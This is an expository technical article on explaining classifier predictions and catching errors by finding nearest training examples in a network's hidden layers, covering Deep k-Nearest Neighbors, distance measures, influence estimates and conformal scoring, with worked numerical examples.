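# Explaining classifier errors with nearest neighbours in hidden layers

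## Hidden layers, nearest neighbours and adversarial examples

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. One way to explain a particular answer is to show a person the training examples that the network processes most like the input, along with their labels. Researchers call this explanation by example. These examples can also help check the answer, since there is reason to distrust it if most of them have a different label from the one the network chose.

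*How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019), a survey of the approach, gives an example in which a network classifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. The training images closest to it, as measured by the network's internal numbers, are labelled 0 but look like 6s. Someone who sees them can reasonably guess that the error comes from the training data, perhaps because somebody mislabelled those images or because some people write a 0 with a tail. Neighbours are not always this informative. In a similar example from *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021), a network classifies a 6 as a 1, and the nearest training image is of a 1. This shows which digit the network confused the 6 with, but not why.

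### Layers and representations

A network of this kind is a chain of functions, its layers. The first layer takes the raw input, for an image the brightness of each pixel, and every later layer takes the output of the one before it. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, write a network with $l$ layers as

$$f(x) = f_{l-1}(\dots f_1(f_0(x)))$$

Each layer consists of neurons that each compute one number, so the layer's output for a given input is a list of numbers, called the input's representation at that layer. In the early layers of an image classifier, this list can have tens of thousands of entries. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. Training sets the weights that control every layer. The network computes an output for a labelled example, a loss function measures how far that output is from the label, and the training procedure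 shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. This procedure does not specify in advance what a hidden layer's numbers should represent.

A list of numbers is also a point in a space with that many dimensions, so one can find the training examples that lie close to a new input. Which examples are close depends on the layer. The final step of a classifier usually just draws flat boundaries between classes, so it can only succeed if the earlier layers produce points that such boundaries can separate. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) describes this process as a gradual loss of irrelevant detail. The slant of a 6 or the thickness of the pen does not affect the label, so the spread within each class should shrink from layer to layer while the class centres stay apart or move further apart. Measurements on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and on a similar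 collection of clothing pictures fit this description.

How much each layer contributes to separating the classes is less settled. Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, measured separation as the logarithm of the variance within classes divided by the variance between them. He and Su had earlier found that in many well-trained networks every layer improves this ratio by about the same factor. Shi and colleagues showed that changing the training can change this pattern. The last layers did most of the separating when training had little randomness and the layers were strongly nonlinear. Adding randomness, for instance through smaller batches of examples or a higher learning rate, shifted more of the separation to earlier layers. So there is no standard depth at which classes become separated, and a layer that gives useful neighbours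 in one network may give poor ones in another.

In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) found the closest training image to each of 1,000 test images at several layers and checked whether its label matched the network's prediction. On MNIST, the two matched for 96.2% of images at the first layer and 99.8% at the last. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, agreement rose from 32.8% to 88.1%. Agreement on MNIST was already so high at the first layer that later layers could raise it very little, which is a reason for caution about any method whose evidence comes mainly from handwritten digits. These figures measure agreement with the network's prediction, which may be wrong.

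A network's last layer can group images very tightly by class. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers that had already stopped making errors on the training set. Across seven datasets and three types of network, the last-layer representations of the training images moved closer to their class average, and the networks came closer to always choosing the class with the nearest average. These measurements cover only training images, and a new image, especially one the network misclassifies, may not fall neatly into any cluster. If new images did cluster this way, last-layer neighbours would be nearly useless for catching errors, because a misclassified image would land in the wrong cluster and all its neighbours would have the wrong label.

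### The nearest-neighbour vote

The *k*-nearest-neighbour rule, which is much older than deep learning, classifies an input by finding the *k* training examples closest to it and taking their most common label. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Interpretable by Design*, apply it with *k* = 5 to the representations of language models. If the five nearest neighbours of the misread 6 are labelled 0, 0, 0, 6 and 6, the rule classifies it as a 0 by three votes to two.

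A variant gives closer neighbours more weight by counting each vote as one divided by the neighbour's distance from the input. If the two 6s are at distance 1 and the three 0s are at distances 2, 2 and 4, the total is 2 for 6 and 1.25 for 0, so the answer changes from 0 to 6. Su and colleagues saw little difference between the weighted and unweighted versions in early experiments with *k* between 1 and 9, and used the unweighted vote.

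Five neighbours out of five support a label more strongly than three out of five, and in the second case a person can look at the two examples with other labels to see what they have in common with the input. The neighbours are the grounds for a prediction when the vote itself produces it. If the prediction comes from the network's own output layer and someone looks up the neighbours afterwards, they are only indirect evidence about how the network computed it, because that computation didn't use them.

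### Softmax confidence

Classifiers normally come with their own measure of certainty. The output layer gives each class *j* a score $z_j$, which can be any number, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_p e^{z_p}}$$

With three classes and scores of 5, 2 and 0, the softmax probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. The largest is the softmax confidence.

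The softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so scores of 105, 102 and 100 give the same probabilities as 5, 2 and 0. The probabilities must also sum to 1 over the classes the network was trained on. A digit classifier that receives a letter of the alphabet must therefore distribute all of its probability among the ten digits, because it has no output for "unlike anything in training". Low confidence is also hard to interpret. Papernot and McDaniel point out that two equal probabilities may mean either that the input is ambiguous or that the training data contained nothing similar.

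Confidence can even grow as an input moves further from the training data. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The scores of such a network are made of linear pieces, so along a straight line far away from the training data, the gap between the top score and the rest typically keeps widening, and softmax turns a wide gap into a probability near 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that these networks almost always produce high confidence there.

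Earlier work found that networks were overconfident on inputs that resemble their training data. Clearly fewer than 90% of the predictions they made with 90% confidence were right. The usual explanation, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), is that large models can memorise their training data and then become as confident as possible on it. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found the opposite error in newer image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, the ConvNeXt model was right 86.2% of the time, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 9.4 percentage points and was mostly too low. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but its average gap was smaller, at 3.8 points.

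A simple rescaling of the scores cut ConvNeXt's gap to 1.6 points, but such corrections depend on the data staying familiar. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images, confidence rose relative to accuracy in all the types of network they tested, though only slightly in the newer ones. Under the heaviest corruption, rescaling left one new model, EVA, worse calibrated than it was without rescaling. So it is no longer safe to say that networks are overconfident as a rule. But even a well-calibrated network will be wrong on some of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, and the score doesn't show which ones, because calibration describes averages over many predictions.

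### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that the classifier gets it wrong. Papernot and McDaniel note that networks often assign more confidence to the wrong class for an adversarial example than to the right class for the original input.

One common measure of the size of a change to an image is the largest change to any single pixel, usually written ε. Another is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. It allows a big change to a few pixels if the other pixels stay the same. Neither measure matches human perception closely. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 lets every pixel of a digit change by a quarter of the range from black to white. That leaves a visible grey haze, though a person can still read the digit.

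Three attacks serve as standard tests:

- The fast gradient sign method computes, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss, and moves all pixels by ε in the harmful direction in one step.
- The basic iterative method takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputing the directions each time and keeping the total change to each pixel within ε.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change, here by the ℓ2 measure, that still gives a wrong class the highest score.

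Papernot and McDaniel ran all three against ordinary networks for MNIST, SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). The table gives the percentage of images that the undefended networks classified correctly.

| Dataset | ε for the first two attacks | Unaltered images | Fast gradient sign | Basic iterative | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 99.2 | 27.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
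| SVHN | 0.05 | 90.6 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| GTSRB | 0.1 | 93.4 | 12.3 | 6.5 | 3.0 |

The single-step attack is the weakest throughout, so a defence that stops only that one has not achieved much.

An adversarial image is almost identical to the original, but by the last layer its representation is close to those of the wrong class. Papernot and McDaniel attribute this to successive layers magnifying the small perturbation. If they are right, the image's nearest neighbours may still have the correct label at early layers but the wrong one at the final layers, and this disagreement would reveal the attack.

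### From one hidden layer to all of them

The idea of explaining a network's predictions through nearest neighbours goes back to *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods* by Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999). For use in medicine, they proposed using a trained model, either a neural network or a decision tree, as a distance measure to find the training cases most similar to the one being explained. As Keane and Kenny describe it, the network predicted deaths from pneumonia, and the method compared a new patient's hidden-layer activations with those of every training patient and returned the closest matches. The 1999 paper doesn't include detailed results or a user trial.

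Shin, Park and colleagues in South Korea were working on a closely related method at the same time. They searched for neighbours among the inputs, but weighted each input feature by its importance to the network. One version measured importance by setting the feature to zero and recording how much the prediction changed. Keane and Kenny consider this work more complete than Caruana's, and complain that later reviews mostly overlook it. They also observe that few people followed up the hidden-layer approach, perhaps because it seemed less transparent. That is understandable for patient records, where every feature has a name. But a single pixel means very little by itself, so once image classifiers became the main concern, it was more natural to compare examples by their hidden representations.

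Papernot and McDaniel returned to the idea in 2018, crediting it to Caruana and colleagues. Their method, Deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN), searches for neighbours at every layer of a trained network. It uses the neighbours' labels to make the prediction and to judge how well the training data support it, whereas earlier work used neighbours to illustrate an answer.

The more familiar kind of explanation is the heatmap, or saliency map, which marks the pixels or words that mattered most to a prediction. Neighbours point to the training data instead, so for the misread 6 only they would bring up the odd-looking 0s. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, describe the simplest way to make a heatmap for text, which is to delete each word in turn, with the others left in place, and measure how far the network's confidence in its answer falls.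 Any faults in the confidence score carry over to the heatmap. For a film review that calls an actor "talented and terribly charismatic", Wallace and colleagues found that the confidence-based heatmap counted "terribly" as evidence against a positive verdict. To fix this, they kept the deletion procedure but replaced confidence with the share of neighbours that have the predicted label.

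## Finding the neighbours and testing whether they matter to the model

To find an input's neighbours, a researcher must choose a layer, a way to scale its activations and a measure of distance, and different choices can turn up different training examples. Even a good search doesn't show whether those examples affected the prediction. A network can process a test image and a training image almost identically, and still give the same answer for the test image if it is trained without that training image.

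### Preparing the representations

After training, the program runs every training example through the network once and saves its representation at the chosen layers, along with a label. It then runs each new input through the same network and compares the input's representation with the saved ones. Papernot and McDaniel save the training data's original labels, whereas Wallace and colleagues describe saving the label that the network predicts for each training example. The two labels match for most examples but differ for those the network gets wrong, including some mislabelled ones. Someone looking for errors in the data would need to see the original label.

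The comparison only works if all the representations have the same length. This is already true for images of a fixed size, but texts vary in length. Wallace and colleagues either take the final state of a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, or keep each neuron's largest value across all positions in the text. In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) worked with BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that produce a list of numbers for every word or part of a word. They used the list for a special marker at the start of the text, which worked better than averaging over the words or taking the largest values.

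Neurons also differ in scale. Suppose one neuron's output varies between 0 and 100 across the training set and another's between 0 and 1. A difference of 5 is small for the first neuron, but it outweighs the biggest difference the second can ever show. Rajani and colleagues therefore normalise each neuron's output $h$:

$$\tilde{h} = \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here μ and σ are that neuron's mean and standard deviation over the training set, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This ε is unrelated to the size of an adversarial change. For a large training set, a sample is enough to estimate μ and σ. Normalising also has a drawback, because a neuron that hardly affects the network's answer now counts as much as one that affects it a lot.

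### Measuring distance

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them as seen from the origin, so it ignores how far out each point lies. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, which makes it sensitive to both angle and length. For a query at (1, 1), each of them picks a different nearest neighbour from the same three candidates:

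| Candidate | Euclidean distance (smaller is closer) | Cosine similarity (larger is closer) | Dot product (larger is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1 |
| (4, 4) | 4.24 | 1.00 | 8 |
| (10, 0) | 9.06 | 0.71 | 10 |

By Euclidean distance, (1, 0) is closer to the query than (4, 4). By cosine similarity, (4, 4) is a perfect match because it points in the same direction as the query. The dot product ranks (10, 0) first because that vector is so long.

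Euclidean distance, dot product and cosine similarity all give the same ranking if every representation has length 1, because the squared Euclidean distance between two such points is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, and their dot product equals their cosine similarity. Otherwise, the right choice depends on what length means in that layer. Cosine similarity ignores length, which is appropriate if (4, 4) comes from a higher-contrast photograph of the same kind of object as (1, 1), but loses useful information if the strength of a pattern helps to tell two classes apart.

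Papernot and McDaniel use cosine similarity to find 75 neighbours at every layer. Rajani and colleagues use Euclidean distance between normalised representations, and only at the last layer, which worked best in their tests. Yadav and Chaudhuri also use the last layer, but with cosine similarity. They chose that layer because its nearest neighbours agreed most often with the network's predictions, although close agreement doesn't help catch the network's mistakes.

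### Weighting neurons by their contribution

All of these distances ignore how the network goes on to use each neuron. The output layer multiplies every neuron in the layer before it by a weight, and a neuron with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the score. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, take these weights into account. In a twin system, a network makes the predictions and a separate nearest-neighbour program, working from the same training data, supplies examples to explain them. Their method compares contributions instead of raw activations (an activation is the output of one neuron). For a simple linear model, the contribution of feature $i$ is

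$$c_i = x_i w_i$$

where $x_i$ is its value and $w_i$ its weight. Apart from a constant, the contributions add up to the model's output.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, with weights of 3 and 0.1 towards the predicted class. The query's activations are (2, 5), and two training examples in that class have activations (1, 5) and (2, 1). By raw activations, the first example is closer to the query, at a distance of 1 against 4. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions of (6, 0.5) for the query and (3, 0.5) and (6, 0.1) for the two examples. By contributions, the second example is much closer, at a distance of 0.4 against 3, because it differs from the query only in the second neuron, which has little effect on the class's score.

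According to Keane and colleagues, this weighting tends to find examples that the network puts in the same class as the query for similar reasons. DkNN instead compares unweighted activations.

Kenny and Keane tested seven ways of weighting features in simple networks for tabular data. Three were global, using one set of weights for every query. One of these changes each input feature by about 20% and measures how much the output changes. The other four were local, calculating weights or contributions separately for each query. One of these fits a linear model to the network's outputs on many slightly altered copies of the query and uses its coefficients as weights. Contributions calculated with DeepLIFT gave the best results. This technique compares each neuron's activation with its value on a reference input and traces the effect of the difference through the network. Keane and Kenny (2019),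 in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, report that DeepLIFT also did best in convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time.

These tests scored the nearest-neighbour program by how often it gave the same answer as the network. A high score is evidence that the program has captured what the network does. But like Yadav and Chaudhuri's measure, the score also counts agreement when the network is wrong. Kenny and Keane regard twin systems as closer to justifying an answer than to describing how the network reached it.

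### One class or all classes

A program can search the whole training set or only the examples in the predicted class. The five nearest neighbours of the misread 6 in the whole set have the labels 0, 0, 0, 6 and 6, but if the program searches only the 0s, it returns five 0s. The labels then can't indicate a possible error, because every neighbour has the predicted label. An adversarial example would also have five neighbours that appear to support the prediction.

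Restricting the search to one class helps show what is typical of that class for the network, but checking whether an answer is right requires searching the other classes too. Weighting by contribution is a compromise that favours the predicted class without excluding the others. Another option is to find the closest example outside the predicted class, called the "nearest unlike neighbour". Keane and colleagues start from these examples to build counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to get a different answer.

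### Storage and search

Hidden-layer representations take up a lot of space. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, a layer with 10,000 neurons and 4 bytes per activation needs 60,000 × 10,000 × 4 = 2.4 billion bytes, or 2.4 GB. The larger early layers can need several times as much. Searching only the last layer needs far less space. The version of BERT that Rajani and colleagues used has 768 numbers per text at that layer, or about 0.18 GB for 60,000 texts.

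Comparing a new input with every saved representation would take 600 million multiplications for the 10,000-neuron layer. Papernot and McDaniel avoid this with locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts points into buckets so that similar points are likely to share one. In the simplest version for cosine similarity, the program cuts the space with random planes through the origin and records which side of each plane a point lies on. Points on the same side of every plane go into the same bucket, and the program compares a new input only with the points in its own bucket.

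The probability that a random plane separates two points is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. With ten planes, two points 45 degrees apart share a bucket about 6% of the time, and two points 5 degrees apart about 75% of the time. So a single set of planes would miss a quarter of these very close neighbours. If the program repeats the procedure with four independent sets and pools the buckets, it misses fewer than 1%. (Papernot and McDaniel used a more refined version that adapts to the data.)

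Wallace and colleagues replaced hashing with a k-d tree, accepting a slower search to get more accurate neighbours. A k-d tree splits the data in two along one coordinate, splits each half along another, and so on. The search can skip any region too far away to contain a closer point, so it need not miss a true neighbour. In spaces with many dimensions, however, it can safely skip few regions and ends up checking most of the data. Missing a few of 75 neighbours hardly changes a count of their labels, but missing one matters more when a person sees only the closest one or two. Rajani and colleagues used FAISS, a software library that speeds up searches through large collections and reduces the memory they need.

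### Testing the similarity measures

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020), Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues set three minimum requirements for a measure that picks out similar training examples. First, its results should depend on what the network has learned. To test this, they ranked the training examples by similarity to a test input, once using the trained network and once using a network with random weights. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the measure depends little on what the network learned. Second, the most similar example should belong to the class the network predicted. Most people would find it nonsensical to be told that a picture shows a cat because it resembles a picture of a dog.

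The third requirement concerns differences within a class. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes of each dataset into two large ones and trained networks to tell the two apart. A merged class might contain both cats and frogs. For inputs that the network classified correctly, they checked whether the most similar example came from the same original class, for example whether a cat was matched with another cat.

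They ran the tests on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, repeating each test ten times with 500 test examples. The table gives the average percentage of inputs that met the second and third requirements, for some of the 14 measures.

| Measure | Depends on training? | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, raw input | No | 61.5 | 64.4 |
| Euclidean, last hidden layer | Yes | 88.0 | 63.1 |
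| Cosine, last hidden layer | Yes | 88.8 | 63.6 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers joined | No | 87.1 | 73.8 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | No | 57.9 | 28.4 |
| Influence function | Yes | 37.2 | 30.9 |
| Dot product of gradients | Yes | 70.1 | 40.3 |
| Cosine of gradients | Yes | 99.6 | 75.3 |

At the last hidden layer, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity did almost equally well on average, though they can disagree completely about particular points. The choice of layers mattered more. Joining all the layers into one long list helped to match cats with cats, presumably because earlier layers keep details that the last one has discarded. But the joined list failed the first test. On some datasets, including MNIST, the random network's all-layer rankings had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the trained network's. DkNN searches each layer separately, so this result doesn't apply to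 it directly, but it suggests that agreement among the neighbours at an early layer may partly reflect how similar the raw images are rather than what the network has learned.

The last two rows compare gradients. An example's gradient lists how its loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Two examples with similar gradients would push the weights in similar directions during training. A new input has no label, so Hanawa and colleagues used the predicted label to calculate its gradient.

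The dot product did badly because it favours long vectors, as it did when it ranked (10, 0) above (4, 4). A few training examples had extremely long gradients, and dot-product measures kept selecting them whatever the test input was. In a logistic regression model, an example's gradient is long when the input is large or the model's prediction is far from the label, so mislabelled and unusual examples are likely to be selected repeatedly. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length.

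The near-perfect 99.6% for the cosine of gradients is less impressive than it looks. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that this measure equals

$$\cos(r, r') \cdot \cos(x, x')$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the two inputs, and $r$ and $r'$ are lists of the model's errors, meaning the predicted probabilities minus 1 for the labelled class and minus 0 for the others. Suppose the model gives a test input probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes and so predicts the first. Its error list is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training example from the first class with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has the list (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and the cosine between the two lists is 0.98. One from the second class with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 has the list (0.3, −0.4, 0.1), and the cosine is −0.84. The labels are built into the measure, and they push examples from other classes down the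 ranking.

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients, and their reasoning holds if the purpose is to give people explanations they find plausible. They worry that people who see an illogical explanation will stop trusting a model even when it is right. To find errors, though, one often wants to see a nearest neighbour from a class other than the predicted one, and the cosine of gradients returns a neighbour from the predicted class 99.6% of the time.

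### Retrieval with a planted trigger

Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, try to avoid choosing a distance at all. Their method borrows from backdoor attacks, in which someone trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever a secret pattern appears in the input. It works in three steps:

1. For each query image, the program looks for a trigger, a pattern that barely changes the network's output when added to that image.
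2. It then briefly retrains the network's final layer so that the query with the trigger falls into an extra, made-up class. Other images should keep their usual class, with or without the trigger.
3. Finally, it adds the trigger to every training image and ranks them by the probability that the altered network gives to the made-up class. The images that move most easily into that class count as the query's nearest neighbours.

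Ghosh and colleagues tested this on MNIST, SVHN, GTSRB and CIFAR-10. In one experiment, they took 200 training images, darkened them or added random noise, and checked whether each method still found the original image. Their method found it more reliably than Euclidean distance or cosine similarity at the layer before the output. This shows that the search is stable under noise, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the images it finds explain the network's answers.

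In another experiment, which used 200 test images, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 chose the best of three sets of neighbours. They chose the new method's set in 76.5% to 97% of cases, depending on the dataset and the network. These figures deserve little weight, because the published prompt labelled the sets as Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and the "proposed method". A fair comparison would have hidden the names and shuffled the order.

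The method also requires some retraining for every query, and the retrained network differs slightly from the one that made the prediction. Like the two ordinary distances, it failed to find the right neighbours when Ghosh and colleagues altered the query adversarially. So it has no obvious advantage for explaining errors caused by adversarial inputs, which DkNN was partly designed to catch.

### Which features make two examples close

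A list of neighbours doesn't show what they have in common with the input. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that someone who can't see why two cases count as similar is unlikely to accept one as an explanation for the other. Neighbours can also mislead, according to *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), if the distance measure used to find them doesn't match human intuition. For example, a person might assume that two photographs are neighbours because both show a dog, when the network placed them close together because both show grass.

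One remedy is to highlight the relevant part of each image. In Keane and Kenny's example, a heatmap highlights the gap at the top of a correctly classified 4. A stroke across that gap might have made it a 9.

A more exact approach is to work out how much each feature adds to the difference in distance. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, do this for nearest-neighbour classifiers with two classes. For a training example $u$ from one class and $v$ from the other, they start from a quantity equal to

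$$z = \lVert x - v\rVert^2 - \lVert x - u\rVert^2$$

which is positive when the input $x$ is closer to $u$. The squared terms in $x$ cancel out, so $z$ is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, just like the output of a simple neuron. Bley and colleagues use this to rewrite the whole classifier as a small neural network that makes exactly the same decisions. With *k* = 5, the deciding pair consists of the third-closest example from each class, because the class whose third example is nearer wins the vote.

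For the query (1, 1), with $u$ = (1, 0) and $v$ = (4, 4), $z$ is 18 − 1 = 17. The first feature contributes 9 and the second 8, so they count about equally towards $u$. The full method spreads the credit over several examples around the deciding pair and has a setting that changes the reference point for the comparison.

To test their method, Bley and colleagues replaced features in order of supposed importance and recorded how soon the classification changed. The method beat two general-purpose techniques on nine of eleven datasets. The biggest gap was on chest X-rays, where it scored 0.19 and the next best technique scored 0.85 (lower is better). The method takes only about as much computation as classifying the input twice.

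*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) instead looks for the smallest change to the input that would alter the answer. In its example, a single-neighbour classifier correctly classifies a handwritten 4, and the search finds which of the 784 pixels would have to change for the nearest training image to be a 9.

Both methods work on the features used to compute the distance, such as pixels or chemical measurements. In a hidden layer, those features are neurons. The same calculation could show which neurons make two examples close, but someone would still have to trace those neurons back to the pixels or words that activated them.

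### Similarity and influence

A training example is similar to an input if the network represents them alike. It has influence if the prediction would have been different without it. As Hanawa and colleagues define it, the influence of training example $i$ is the change in the loss on a test input when that example is left out of training:

$$\text{influence}_i = \ell(z_{\text{test}}; \hat{\theta}_{-i}) - \ell(z_{\text{test}}; \hat{\theta})$$

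Here $\hat{\theta}$ stands for the network's weights after normal training and $\hat{\theta}_{-i}$ for its weights after training without example $i$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the label in question. If that probability is 0.9 with the example and 0.8 without it, the influence is 0.223 − 0.105, or about 0.118. The influence is positive if training on the example raised the label's probability and negative if it lowered it.

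A training example can easily be similar to an input without having much effect on how the model classifies it. Suppose the training set contains fifty nearly identical pictures of a stop sign. A new picture of the same sign will be very similar to all of them, but removing any one would make almost no difference because forty-nine remain. An odd or mislabelled example can also shift the boundary between two classes and change the predictions for inputs that don't look much like it.

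Retraining the network once for every training example would take far too long, so researchers estimate each example's influence with an influence function. This combines the gradients of the training example and the example being explained with a matrix describing how the gradient of the training loss changes as the weights change. Rajani and colleagues note that the estimate is accurate only when the loss is strictly convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl), which it isn't in deep networks. They also found their neighbour search about 300 times faster than influence functions on datasets of fewer than 2,000 examples, and the advantage grew on larger ones. Researchers have nevertheless used influence functions to detect adversarial examples.

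The tests by Hanawa and colleagues fail a method when the example it ranks as most influential belongs to another class. The most influential example may well do so, so the influence function's low scores in these tests don't show that it estimates influence badly.

### Removing neighbours and retraining

The most direct way to test whether neighbours matter is to remove them from the training set and retrain the network. Rajani and colleagues did this with BERT on a small part of SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They looked up 16 neighbours for each of the 1,666 training examples. Then they removed the tenth of the examples that appeared most often as neighbours, about 167, and retrained from scratch. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.6% over three runs, compared with 1.2% when they removed the same number at random.

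Removing 30% of the examples lowered accuracy by a further 6%, against 4% for random removal. So the extra loss of accuracy compared with random removal was 3.4% for the first 167 examples, and only about another 2% for the next 333. The effect seems to come largely from a fairly small group of examples that are neighbours to many others.

The experiment shows that examples which are often neighbours are, as a group, more useful for training than random ones. Rajani and colleagues conclude that a prediction for a specific test example is closely tied to its neighbours in the training set, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Frequent neighbours might be useful because they are typical of their class or correctly labelled, and the random comparison doesn't control for either. Also, no one removed the neighbours of a single test example and checked whether its prediction changed.

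Yadav and Chaudhuri ran that more specific test by removing the nearest neighbours of 500 test images at the last layer and retraining the network from scratch. On MNIST, the predicted label changed for at most five of the 500 images (1%). On CIFAR-10, it changed for between 19% and 23%, a seemingly substantial effect that didn't increase when they removed more neighbours. Removing one neighbour changed 21.2% of the predictions, and removing twenty changed 19.5%.

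A network trained twice on the same data can also give different answers, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Yadav and Chaudhuri don't report how many labels changed after retraining on the full dataset or after removing random images, so we can't tell how much of the 20% or so is due to the missing neighbours. It may be very little, because removing neighbours that helped the network should have raised the loss on the test image. On CIFAR-10 the average loss fell for every number of neighbours removed, and it fell for more than two thirds of the images.

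Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining training examples usually contain enough information to make up for the missing ones, as with the stop signs. They got similar results when they removed the examples that an influence function ranked highest, with 19% to 23% of labels changing on CIFAR-10 and none on MNIST. That comparison was limited because, to save time, they used only 100 test images and searched for influential examples among only 1,000 training images.

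This uncertainty largely goes away when the neighbours' vote produces the prediction. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) describes how to find a set of training examples whose removal would change the vote. The method ranks all training examples by distance from the input, removes the closest one with the predicted label, and counts the votes of the *k* closest that remain. It repeats this until the majority changes. If the five nearest neighbours have the labels 0, 0, 0, 6 and 6 and the sixth is another 6, removing a single 0 changes the answer from 0 to 6. The method needs no retraining because the nearest-neighbour rule has no training stage of its own. However, it keeps the representations fixed, even though the network that produced them also learned from the removed examples.

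## Scoring a prediction by its neighbours' labels

Counting the neighbours' labels gives an answer, but it doesn't show how much disagreement is normal. Having 60 of 75 neighbours share a label may be typical for a blurry house number but very unusual for a clean handwritten digit. DkNN therefore compares the disagreement around a new input with the disagreement around examples whose correct labels are known. This comparison comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed from the late 1990s onwards.

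### The DkNN algorithm

DkNN starts with a network that has finished its ordinary training. It also needs a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that played no part in the training. For each new input, the algorithm takes five steps:

1. It runs the input through the network and finds, at every layer, the *k* training examples with the closest representations.
2. It collects the labels of these neighbours.
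3. For each candidate label, it counts the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. This count is the input's nonconformity under that label.
4. It works out what share of the calibration examples have a nonconformity at least as high under their own correct labels. This share is the candidate label's empirical p-value.
5. It predicts the label with the largest p-value.

Papernot and McDaniel write the nonconformity of input $x$ under label $j$, and the p-value of that label, as

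$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}\left|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\}\right| \qquad p_j(x)=\frac{\left|\{\alpha\in A:\alpha\geq\alpha(x,j)\}\right|}{|A|}$$

Here $\Omega_\lambda$ is the list of neighbours' labels at layer λ, with repeats, and $A$ is the list of nonconformity scores from the calibration set.

The algorithm also reports the prediction's confidence and credibility. Confidence is 1 minus the second-largest p-value and is unrelated to softmax confidence. Credibility is the largest p-value, which belongs to the predicted label.

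Suppose a network has three layers, *k* is 5, and a photograph has these neighbours:

| Layer | Neighbours labelled cat | Neighbours labelled dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 |

The nonconformity is 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 for "dog" and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 for "cat". Suppose also that 20 calibration examples have scores of 0 (twelve times), 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. Two of the 20 scores are 6 or more, so the p-value of "dog" is 0.10. None is 9 or more, so the p-value of "cat" is 0. DkNN predicts "dog", with a confidence of 1 and a credibility of 0.10.

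A label's p-value can only fall as its nonconformity rises, so DkNN normally predicts the label with the most neighbours across all the layers, in this case "dog" with 9 out of 15. The calibration set affects how DkNN scores the prediction but not which label it predicts.

The exception is when labels have the same p-value. If the 15 neighbours were six dogs, five cats and four frogs, the nonconformity would be 9 for dog, 10 for cat and 11 for frog. All three exceed the highest calibration score, so every label would have a p-value of 0, and the program would need another rule to choose between them. Papernot and McDaniel say that identical p-values are uncommon in practice, but ties are most likely for the strangest inputs, which DkNN is supposed to catch.

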